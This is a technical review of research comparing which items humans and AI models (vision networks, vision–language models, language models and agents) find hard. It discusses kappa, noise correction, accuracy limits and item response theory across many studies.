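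Animals without human language can find much the same pictures hard as people do. In *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques*, performance on 400 images correlated with that of people at 0.77 for macaques and 0.73 for marmosets. For comparison, two sets of human data from slightly different experiments correlated at 0.90.

Geirhos and colleagues moved to single responses in 2020. Their largest experiment used 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. These are some of the kappas they found:

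| Pair of observers | Kappa on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

AlexNet dates from 2012, and ResNet-50 is a later standard classifier. CORnet-S was designed to be more like a brain, with recurrent connections that let it process its own intermediate results again. Its developers had called it the best current model of the brain pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Yet its highest kappa with any person was below the lowest kappa between two people. With 1,280 images, unrelated errors would rarely produce a kappa above 0.06, so these networks probably shared some errors with people, but only a few.

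Across the 16 standard networks in the study, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did not reliably agree more with people. They agreed more on silhouettes and less on ordinary photographs, while accuracy did not predict agreement on cue-conflict images or line drawings. The result for photographs is weak because it comes from two participants and very few errors.

The 2021 benchmark model-vs-human extended the comparison to 52 models and reported partial success in closing the gap between models and people. According to Qian and colleagues, models trained on larger and more varied collections of images agreed more with people. But agreement remained low, even for models that coped well with altered pictures. Models trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a network, also made different errors from people.

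### Correcting for noise and unequal accuracy

These kappas compare networks, which always give the same answer to the same picture, with people, who don't. Alvarez and Konkle therefore re-analysed the silhouettes, line drawings and cue-conflict images from 2020 with decision-margin consistency, which correlates a network's margins with the share of people who got each picture right. In all three experiments, agreement between people rose substantially but agreement between networks and people rose only a little, so the gap, if anything, widened.

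Part of this widening follows mathematically from averaging. If single responses correlate at 0.33 between two people and at 0.10 between a network and a person, using averages of ten people raises the correlation between people to 0.83 but the network's correlation with people to only 0.16. Relative to the noise ceiling, the network's correlation is 0.17 in both cases. The re-analysis therefore rules out that noisy human responses were hiding close agreement, but it doesn't show that networks are less like people than the original kappas implied.

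A more serious objection to the early results is that unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can be. Alvarez and Konkle report that people were right on 87% of the line drawings. With a person of that accuracy, a network that was right on half of the drawings could have a kappa of at most 0.26, and one that was right on 30% could have at most 0.12. Qian and colleagues suggest that this limit may also explain some of the progress reported in 2021. Models trained on more data were more accurate on altered pictures, which by itself raised the highest kappa they could reach.

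To get around the problem, Qian and colleagues compared decision variables instead of answers. They used recordings of 100 neurons from each of two macaques that had looked at 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories, and correlated the evidence in those recordings with the evidence in the networks:

| Comparison | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
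| 43 networks trained on ImageNet, with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets, with the monkeys | 0.24 |

Among the 43 networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to resemble the monkeys less (correlation −0.70). Training on more data did not increase the resemblance, whereas in the 2021 benchmark it increased agreement as measured by kappa.

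The gap between networks and primates also appeared when Qian and colleagues computed kappa on these data, after fitting the same kind of classifier to the neurons and to the networks. Kappa was 0.22 between the monkeys, 0.23 on average between networks, and 0.13 between networks and monkeys.

The baseline of 0.57 comes from a single pair of animals, and monkeys may be a poor substitute for people here. A 2026 commentary, *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, describes a study in which monkeys learned to sort pictures by many rules. Overall, the monkeys most resembled networks trained on images alone, while people most resembled networks trained to match images with language. The study pooled results across tasks, so it does not show whether monkeys and networks failed on the same pictures.

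### When networks are as accurate as people

By 2025, the best networks recognised heavily altered pictures at least as well as people did. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions that were unlikely to occur in pictures from the web. One rebuilt a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covered it with geometric shapes. The researchers tested 58 models and 19 people, who each classified about 600 pictures into 16 categories. On three of the distortions the best model was far more accurate than the best person, and on the other three they were roughly equal. Even so, kappas between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, the same range as in 2021.

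Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. The range alone is weak evidence for that, because typical values could have risen within it and the pictures were different from those of 2021. A large gap in accuracy also limits the values kappa can take, whether the model is better or worse than people.

Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, asked whether the disagreement depends on how long people look. If networks resemble early human vision and the differences arise only in later processing, people who see a picture very briefly and must answer at once should agree more with networks.

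People saw each picture for between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and then had 800 milliseconds to tap one of eight categories on a touchscreen. Each participant completed 5,760 trials over two days. The pictures were unaltered, grey, noisy or blurred. Ten networks classified the same pictures. Unaltered pictures produced too few errors for a stable kappa, so the main results come from the noisy and blurred ones.

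When people viewed an image for 8.3 milliseconds, they were guessing, and their kappa with the networks was about 0. Kappa rose with viewing time but never exceeded 0.4. From 17 milliseconds onwards, people agreed more with each other than with the networks. The networks' size, architecture and training had no clear effect on agreement beyond what came with higher accuracy.

These results count against the hypothesis, though less strongly than they seem to, because human accuracy also changed with viewing time. At 17 milliseconds people were right on only about 40% of pictures, while the modern networks averaged 87% on noisy pictures and 83% on blurred ones. Two observers with accuracies of 40% and 85% cannot have a kappa above 0.21, whereas two people who are both right 40% of the time can have a kappa as high as 1. To separate the effect of viewing time from that of accuracy, researchers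 would have to make the networks' pictures harder until accuracies matched at each viewing time, or use a measure that does not depend on accuracy. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann also estimate that people still had up to 200 milliseconds for later processing, so they can't completely rule out such processing.

The same study checked two possible faults in the earlier experiments, one of which was ambiguous pictures. Of 788 unaltered pictures that at least one person had misclassified in an older dataset, at least 74 had some ambiguity in their labels. But when Klein, Brendel and Wichmann removed such pictures from the 2021 data, the average kappa between people on unaltered pictures fell only from 0.43 to 0.40, a change well within the noise.

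The other possible fault was that the earlier experiments took their pictures from ImageNet's training set, which many of the networks had already seen. For unaltered pictures, kappa between ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained with CLIP was 0.67 on the validation set but 0 on the training set, with over 1,000 pictures from each. For noisy and blurred pictures, the kappas from the two sets correlated above 0.93. The earlier results are therefore probably sound for strongly altered pictures but doubtful for ordinary photographs.

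### Three-dimensional shape

Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, tested whether people and image models can recognise an unfamiliar object from a new angle. In each trial of their benchmark, MOCHI, two images show the same object from different viewpoints and a third shows a different object, which the observer has to pick out. Over 500 people gave about 35,000 responses to roughly 2,000 of these triplets, with objects ranging from chairs to computer-generated nonsense shapes.

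People scored 78% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. The best network, the largest version of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, scored 44%. Networks trained to fill in missing parts of images did no better than chance.

Despite this gap, the triplets that were harder for DINOv2 also tended to be harder for people. DINOv2's accuracy on single triplets correlated with human accuracy at 0.35. When Bonnen and colleagues averaged the triplets within each of 25 conditions, such as faces or lamps, the correlation rose to 0.58, although with so few conditions the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.79. People also took longer over the triplets on which DINOv2 did badly, which suggests that some triplets were hard for both, even if people eventually got them right.

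Noise in the human data explains very little of why the correlation across triplets is weak, because the item accuracies of two halves of the participants correlated at 0.93. Bonnen and colleagues give the corrected correlation as 0.37 in the text but 0.28 in a table. They say they divided by the reliability, and dividing the uncorrected correlation of 0.35 by 0.93 gives 0.38, so the value in the text is about right. The table's value would require an uncorrected correlation of 0.26.

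Neither value uses the proper noise ceiling, which is 0.98 after the Spearman–Brown correction and square root described in an earlier section. With that ceiling, the corrected correlation is 0.36. The text also describes 0.37 as a share of explainable variance, but that share is the square of the corrected correlation, or 13%. A split-half reliability of 0.93 is surprisingly high for an average of about 17 responses per triplet, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, because a reliability of 0.70 would raise the corrected correlation only to 0.39.

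In February 2026, a network called VGGT reached human accuracy on this task without being trained on it (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026, *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*). VGGT learns from several pictures of the same scene taken from different places. It predicts where the camera was, how far away each point is, and how certain these predictions are. The researchers gave it the three images in pairs and took as its answer the image whose pairs produced the least certainty.

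| Observer | Score (0% is guessing) |
|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% |
| People | 78.9% |
| DINOv2, large version | 28.5% |

The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant. DINOv2 is a fair baseline because it is VGGT's first stage, so the improvement must come from the stages VGGT adds and from learning to relate different views. The other multi-view networks in the study did not reach human accuracy.

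Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa also report that VGGT predicts human accuracy with a correlation of 0.83 and human response times with a correlation of 0.80. These are correlations between averages of many triplets, so they aren't directly comparable with DINOv2's 0.35. For accuracy, the researchers sorted the triplets by how much higher VGGT's certainty was for the matching pair than for the others, then divided them into 30 bins and compared the bins. People scored 63.0% in the bin where this difference was smallest and 92.5% in the bin where it was largest.

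Averaging within bins removes most of the variation that VGGT's certainty does not explain. With 50 triplets per bin, a correlation of only about 0.2 across single triplets could produce the binned correlation of 0.83. VGGT's certainty is therefore related to which triplets are hard for people, but the binned correlation can't show how strongly.

The same applies to response times. The researchers measured how quickly VGGT solved a triplet by counting how many of its 24 layers it needed before it settled on the right answer. People averaged 3.2 seconds on the group of triplets that VGGT solved fastest and 4.2 seconds on the group it solved slowest. After adjustment for VGGT's certainty, the correlation was 0.16, and its very small p-value implies that it was calculated across single triplets rather than groups. The link is real but weak at that level. It remains open whether VGGT fails on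 the same triplets as people more often than DINOv2 does.

### Recent vision–language models

For vision–language models, which take images and text and answer in words, the result depends on the model and the task. The widest comparison is in *More Accurate, Less Human*, which tested 45 models, including 23 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It used 80 of the silhouettes from the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, along with the responses of the original ten people. This is a selection of the results:

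| Observer | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.436 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |

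Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person. Only the first four in the table, all among those 34, agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, as measured by kappa.

ResNet-50 links this study to the older ones. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested averaged 54% on silhouettes, but here ResNet-50 reached 73.8%, partly because the researchers fitted its final step to the other 80 silhouettes. Its accuracy was almost the same as people's, but its kappa was only 0.315, so unequal accuracy can't explain the low kappa.

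Across all 45 models, the more accurate ones tended to err more like people, despite the paper's title, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and kappa. Among the closed models, however, average kappa fell from 0.47 for the nine with accuracies between 75% and 80% to 0.41 for the twelve above 80%. The larger gap in accuracy between these top models and people may explain some of this decline.

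Newer versions did not consistently agree more with people. Kappa fell from 0.589 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.329 for Opus 4.7, then rose to 0.389 for Opus 4.8. With only 80 silhouettes, changing one answer on a picture that two of the ten people recognised moves kappa by about 0.03, so small differences between models mean little.

The human value of 0.489, which *More Accurate, Less Human* calls a ceiling, is only the level that a second person reaches. A better measure of how closely a model matched people is its correlation with the share of people who recognised each silhouette. The correlation was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, and 0.53 for SigLIP, or about 0.85 and 0.56 after correcting for noise in the human data. If the human shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the highest possible correlation for a model that is either right or wrong on each picture would be 0.87. Opus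 4.6 therefore failed on nearly the same silhouettes as people. However, the silhouettes and the human responses have been public for years and could have been in the model's training data.

This agreement on silhouettes did not carry over to another task in the same study. People saw sets of three photographs of objects and picked the object least similar to the other two. Over 500 such sets, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most common human answer 40% of the time, while always choosing the first object would have matched it 39% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, at 56%. When people repeated the test, the most common answer stayed the same for 86% of the sets. This task has no objectively right answer, so it measures agreement on choices rather than on errors.

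A newer benchmark, *AppCon-Bench* (November 2026), tests how models and people perceive materials when an object's shape or the lighting changes. People were significantly more accurate than the models on all four tasks that required matching an image to a reference. In a fifth task without a reference, most of the larger models did as well as people or better. Larger models, with 27 to 38 billion parameters, tended to have higher kappas with people than smaller ones. They were also more accurate, so at least some of that increase could come from their smaller accuracy gap with people.

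## Do language models fail on the same questions as people?

Research on language models often confuses whether a model fails on the same questions as people with whether it can predict which questions people will find hard. On the 200-item test from earlier sections, a model that got everything right would have a kappa of 0 with the person, but it might still be able to predict the 40 items the person would miss. A weak model could share most of the person's errors without being able to predict any of them.

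### Everyday explanations

The strongest evidence of shared errors comes from Arthur's *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which tested 120 people and eight language models on 160 very short stories with the middle missing. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The two options for the middle are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that a phone rang during a performance, and the phone is correct. About 30 people answered each item, and they were right 78.8% of the time.

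The share of models that got an item right correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did, after adjusting for the item's length. People averaged 84.6% on items that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% on items that at least three quarters got wrong. The correlation with human accuracy on each item was lower for single models, at 0.42 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.53 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.60 for Qwen3-32B.

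Arthur reports the reliability of people's reaction times but not of their accuracies, which we can estimate from the results for DeepSeek-R1. People scored 82.5% on the items it got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. With the correlation of 0.53, this implies that human item accuracies had a standard deviation of about 20 points and that DeepSeek-R1 was right on 89% of items, ten points more than people. With 30 people per item, the reliability would be about 0.89, so correcting for noise in the human accuracies raises the 0.67 only to 0.71. By the same calculation, the answers of one more person, responding to each item once, would correlate with the group's item accuracies at about 0.44. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B therefore predicted which items people miss better than another person would.

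Some of this agreement may come from faults in the answer key, as with the image labels discussed earlier. Guessing gives 50% on a question with two options, so an average of 47.8% suggests that most people preferred the "wrong" explanation on some items. Arthur argues that the shared errors are evidence against the models having memorised the answers, but disputed answer keys could produce them too.

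### Word puzzles

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, tested models on 200 Dutch puzzles that each ask for one word to fit three clues. "Advocaat", for example, is the surname of a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog, and the Dutch word for lawyer. Three people attempted each puzzle, and 54% of their answers were right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 88.8% and solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed.

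Three answers are too few to show that people in general cannot solve a puzzle. People gave no correct answers to 43 puzzles, one to 47, two to 53 and three to 57. These counts imply a kappa of 0.33 between two people and a reliability of 0.60 for the three answers combined. They also closely fit a beta distribution, a standard way to describe how success rates vary. Under this distribution, a fourth person would solve about 22% of the puzzles that the first three missed. The table compares this hypothetical person with some of the models, using kappas calculated from the published accuracies.

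| Observer | All 200 puzzles | The 43 that all three people missed | The 57 that all three people solved | Kappa with one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fourth person (estimate) | 54% | 22% | 81% | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.3% | 21.3% | 55.8% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 31.8% | 78.1% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | 31.4% | 78.9% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 69.9% | 46.5% | 87.4% | 0.23 |
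| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 88.8% | 72.5% | 95.3% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are the fairest comparison because they were about as accurate as people. Their kappas are a little below the human value of 0.33, but with 200 puzzles the difference could be due to chance. After correcting for noise in the human answers, GPT-4.1 has a correlation of about 0.47 with people's true success rates, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-R1 on the stories.

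Sol's kappa of 0.12 is low partly because it could not exceed 0.26 at these accuracies. More than half of Sol's errors fell on the 43 puzzles that all three people missed, although these make up only about a fifth of the test. So Sol solves most of the puzzles that people miss, and most of the few puzzles it fails are hard for people too.

Agreement was also modest in the Spelling Bee, a daily *New York Times* puzzle in which players form as many words as they can from seven letters, always using one particular letter. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the words that models missed in 58 puzzles with the success rates of 10,000 players per puzzle. The rank correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. The models' accuracy varied widely, with GPT-5-mini finding 68% of the words and Qwen3-32B only 23%.

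With 10,000 players, the human data contain almost no noise to correct for. But a model either finds a word or misses it, which limits the rank correlation. If GPT-5-mini had missed exactly the 32% of words that were hardest for people, the correlation would have been 0.81. The actual correlation was 0.41, about half that.

Some words that models nearly always missed were easy for people. For example, 91% of players found "data", while the models missed it 94% of the time. Tuck and Verma suggest that models neglect words with unusual letter patterns. Practice could also explain part of the difference, because regular players may remember answers that recur. Across the 58 puzzles, "data" was an answer in five, "nana" in four and "acai" in three. Players could also use hints.

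Models agreed with each other at 0.46, more than any of them agreed with people. However, agreement between models was measured on whole puzzles, and agreement with people on single words. Whole-puzzle scores are less noisy, as Tuck and Verma point out, so we can't conclude from these numbers that models resemble each other more than they resemble people.

### Difficulty estimated from many models

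Instead of comparing one model with people, researchers can treat many models as a class of students and estimate how hard each question is for them. The usual method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that a test taker answers an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

so it is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers.

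In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated how difficult the questions in six benchmarks are for language models, using results from more than 4,000 models on each benchmark. These estimates had little or no correlation with most of the human measures of difficulty they tried, such as school grade, question length and expert ratings. The highest correlations were 0.56 with answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 with the number of solution steps in GSM8K, though the correlation with the number of steps in MATH was −0.08.

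Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. Their data can't establish whether models and people fail on the same questions, because no people answered the questions. A school grade indicates when pupils learn a topic, but it is a poor guide to how many will get a particular question wrong.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used difficulty data from real students. They gave 21 models questions from four exams and compared the difficulties estimated from the models' errors with those for students:

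| Exam | Rank correlation with student difficulty | Questions that over 90% of models got right |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% |

Sampling noise in the human data does not explain the low correlation for the medical exam. More than 300 students answered each question, so the human accuracies would have a reliability above 0.9 even if their standard deviation across questions were only 10 percentage points. Correcting for that noise would still give a correlation of at most 0.14 after rounding.

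The models' high accuracy is a better explanation. On three quarters of the medical questions, at most two of the 21 models were wrong, so their answers give little information for ranking those questions by difficulty. Even among the third of questions that were hardest for students, 70% were each solved by over 90% of the models. Questions that were easy for students but hard for models were rare. In every exam, at least half of the models solved nearly all of the questions that were easiest for students.

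### Predicting what students find hard

Li, Chen and colleagues also showed each model the questions with their correct answers and asked it to rate how difficult they were. A model can do this well even if it would answer every question correctly, so high accuracy doesn't limit the result. Averaged over the four exams, the rank correlation between a model's ratings and the questions' difficulty for students was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for GPT-4.1, the best model. GPT-5 had the highest correlation on the medical exam, 0.36, but only 0.25 on SAT mathematics.

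Correcting for limits in the human data would barely change these values. For the SAT, the only human data were labels of easy, medium or hard. If the three groups were equally large, a perfect ranking of the questions could still reach a correlation of 0.94 with these labels.

Variation in the models' own ratings matters more. Li, Chen and colleagues had each model rate the questions first without a role and then as a weak, an average and a strong student. No single role helped consistently, but averaging the four ratings raised GPT-5 from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1 from 0.44 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the gains to noise averaging out. When the models answered the questions in these roles, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, so a model told to be a weak student did not make a weak student's errors.

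Across the four exams, difficulty estimated from the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty, the same as a typical model's ratings. The study describes the errors as an even worse guide than the ratings, which is true when they are compared with the ratings of the better models, such as GPT-4.1.

A model's difficulty ratings were also only weakly related to its own errors. Across pairs of one question a model got wrong and one it got right, the model rated the one it got wrong as harder 56% of the time on average and 67% of the time for GPT-5, compared with 50% for guessing. These models therefore could not have predicted human difficulty from their own difficulty with the questions.

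The newest model in the study is GPT-5, released in August 2025, and later models may better predict which questions students find difficult. Higher accuracy alone is no reason to expect this, since GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4.1 but made worse predictions.

### Judgments without a right answer

Agreement can also be measured on questions that have no correct answer. Most of the experiments in CogGym, the collection by Wu and colleagues described earlier, ask for judgments such as how much blame someone deserves. On text, as already reported, the best R² was 0.59, against a human reference value of 0.93. The gap was similar on images (0.58 against 0.95) and larger on video (0.43 against 0.92). Correcting for noise in the human judgments would raise the best R² to only about 0.6 on text and images, and to between 0.45 and 0.47 on video.

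Wu and colleagues compared the accuracy of people and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 experiments with right answers. People averaged 79% and the model 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model matched human responses better in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to people's (r = 0.72). So the mismatch in these experiments does not arise because the model is too accurate.

*Pseudowords as probes*, described earlier, tested Italian speakers on made-up words in two experiments. In the first, they chose which of two made-up words was closer in meaning to a real one, such as "enfi" or "mavinchi" for "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In the second, they matched a made-up word to one of two real words. The five language models agreed with individual participants 49–59% of the time in the first experiment and 44–60% in the second. Guessing would give 50% in both. fastText, an older program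 that represents words by their letter sequences, reached 66% and 58%.

These percentages look low partly because the participants often disagreed with each other. The item averages were reliable, with corrected split-half correlations of 0.85 and 0.90, but participants were nearly evenly split on many items. Given these splits, a model that always chose the majority answer would agree with individuals at most 71% of the time, and two participants would agree with each other about 59% of the time. Several models in the second experiment therefore agreed with participants about as often as another participant would, but most models in the first were close to chance. fastText had an advantage in both experiments because the experimenters had used it to select the word pairs.

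### Human time and the success of AI agents

For long tasks, researchers often measure human difficulty by the time people need. METR, a research organisation, uses this measure to describe the abilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a curve for each agent that relates this time to the agent's probability of success. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

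A steeper curve means that human time and agent failure are more closely related. The average slope on METR's original tasks was about 0.6 (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025), so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. At that slope, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

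The correlation for single tasks depends on the range of task lengths. Suppose an agent has a horizon of half an hour and attempts each of many tasks once, with task lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 16 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the correlation between the logarithm of human time and success would be about −0.62. If the tasks took people only 2 to 30 minutes and the horizon was in the middle of that range, the correlation would be about −0.32.

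The relation between human time and difficulty for AI systems is even weaker for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty rose with human time overall but hardly at all in this range, so human time is a poor predictor of which of these tasks an agent will fail. An increase in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

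The human times are also uncertain. METR typically had about four attempts per task, and Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurements and used a value from an expert instead. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measured times come only from successful attempts, so a task that most people fail may look easy if the few who succeed are quick.

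On mathematical problems, the relation between human and model difficulty looks very strong for groups of problems but weaker for single ones. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used 50 problems from a website that records how soon after publication each was solved. They took the average time of the five fastest solvers as the human time. A simple curve relating this time to model success had a median R² of 0.92, but only after they had grouped the problems into bins, which raises such figures, as it did for VGGT in the previous section. The closest result for single problems relates human time to the amount of text a model generated per correct answer, with an R² often between 0.4 and 0.6. This analysis included only problems that the model solved at least half the time.

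Human time predicts agents' failures less well on everyday computer work. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, 76.3% of the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those that were easy for people. *BRIDGE* (2026) reverses METR's approach and predicts how long people would need for a task from how well models do on it. The accuracy of these predictions is limited by how closely human time and model performance are related, which the OSWorld 2.0 results suggest will vary by field.

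### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies measure human difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found near-zero correlations using school grades, lengths and ratings, while studies that recorded people's answers found at least some agreement. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) uses another human measure, how well human scorers agree when they mark pupils' short answers. Their agreement had no detectable effect on how well language models marked the same answers. But the analysis covered only ten exam questions, too few for even a correlation of 0.6 to be statistically significant.

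Agreement also depends on the task. In Arthur's stories, an ambiguous sentence can mislead both people and models. A medical exam tests facts that students may have forgotten but most models know, and the Spelling Bee requires a search through letters, which models may do very differently from people. Arthur's headline figure also averages eight models, which removes some of each model's quirks, while the Spelling Bee correlations are for one model at a time.

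How a model's strength affects its agreement with people depends on whether the model is below or above the human level. In the Dutch puzzles, kappa was highest for the models closest to human accuracy and lower for both weaker and stronger ones, partly because unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can be. In the exams, most models were so accurate that they made few errors to compare. In CogGym, larger models matched people better. A study can therefore find that models become more like people as they improve if it tests weak models, or less like people if it tests strong models on an easier test.

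## Why can two systems with the same accuracy find different items hard?

An item can be hard for reasons that affect everyone, such as a blurred picture or an ambiguous sentence, or for reasons that affect only people or only a particular model. We can write this as a sum:

people's difficulty = shared part + part specific to people

model's difficulty = shared part + part specific to the model

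Difficulty here means the error rate that an unlimited number of responses would give, so it contains no noise. If the three parts are unrelated, the true correlation between the two difficulties depends only on how much of the variance across items comes from the shared part:

true correlation = √(shared portion for people × shared portion for the model)

If the shared part makes up 30% of the variance in each system's item difficulty, the correlation between the two is √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.3, regardless of the systems' average accuracy.

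We also can't tell from the correlation which side is unusual. It would still be 0.3 if the shared part made up 90% of the variance for people and 10% for the model. In that case, most of what makes items hard for people would also make them hard for the model, but the model would have many other sources of difficulty.

Noise lowers the observed correlation further, so several situations can produce the same result. Here are four that all lead to an observed correlation of 0.27:

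| Shared portion on each side | Reliability of the human data | Reliability of the model data | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Reliability estimates help distinguish system-specific difficulty from measurement noise as explanations for an observed correlation of 0.27. If both reliabilities are 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.30, and most of the difficulty is specific to each system. If both are 0.27, the corrected correlation is 1, and noise accounts for the low observed value. With 200 items, the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation is 0.14 to 0.39. The corrected interval is 0.15 to 0.44 with reliabilities of 0.90, and 0.51 to more than 1 with reliabilities of 0.27. Even a fairly small test can therefore distinguish the two cases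 if the reliabilities are well estimated.

Alvarez and Konkle list four things that determine whether a perceptual decision is correct: how well the internal representation separates the possible answers, how the observer turns that representation into a response (the read-out), random noise, and response bias. The same four things apply to language models. Noise lowers reliability, while differences in the other three create difficulty specific to each system.

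### Different evidence

Two systems can recognise the same objects by different cues. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They compared networks trained to different degrees on pictures with replaced textures, which makes a network rely more on shape. The network with the weakest preference for shape followed it in 20.5% of its decisions between shape and texture, and had a kappa of 0.066 with people. The network with the strongest preference followed shape in 81.4% of these decisions and had a kappa of 0.195 with people, compared with 0.331 between people.

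Part of this increase comes from the scoring. Only the shape counts as the right answer, so a network that classifies by texture gets most of the images wrong. The standard ResNet-50 was right on 18% of the images and people on about 78%, which limits kappa to at most 0.12. The experiment shows that the choice of cue causes much of the disagreement on these images, but not whether a network that uses shape fails on the same shapes as people.

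The size of the effect also depends on the images. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that all the models it tested relied more on shape when the background texture was less conspicuous. It also points out that people in the original experiments answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that on cue-conflict images, the errors of vision–language models are closer to people's errors than those of networks trained on ImageNet are. The vision–language models' errors also resemble those of their own vision encoders, the components that process the image, which suggests that many of the errors arise in the encoder.

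What a system can get from an item also depends on its experience and knowledge. One way to study this is to give models the same questions in different languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used the previous section's method for separating a question's difficulty from the models' overall ability. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the questions were significantly easier or harder relative to the rest in other languages than in English. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, the average was 31.8%. When a model had an even chance of getting a question right, changing the language shifted that chance by about 22 percentage points on average.

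Swahili had the highest share of changed questions on MMLU, at 69%. Models were probably trained on far less Swahili than English, but translation errors and the way models receive text in different languages could also contribute.

Language models receive text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters or digits. Singh and Strouse's *Tokenization counts* (2024) studied how this affects addition. GPT-3.5 received long numbers in groups of three digits counted from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. When commas forced grouping from the right, as in 8,302,080, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators worked about as well. Adding tokens without changing the grouping did not help, so the improvement came from the grouping.

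Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from sums whose answer had more digits than either of the numbers added. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these right with the original grouping. Having more carries makes sums harder for people, but it had no clear effect on GPT-3.5. So GPT-3.5 and a person could have the same accuracy on a set of sums and fail on quite different ones.

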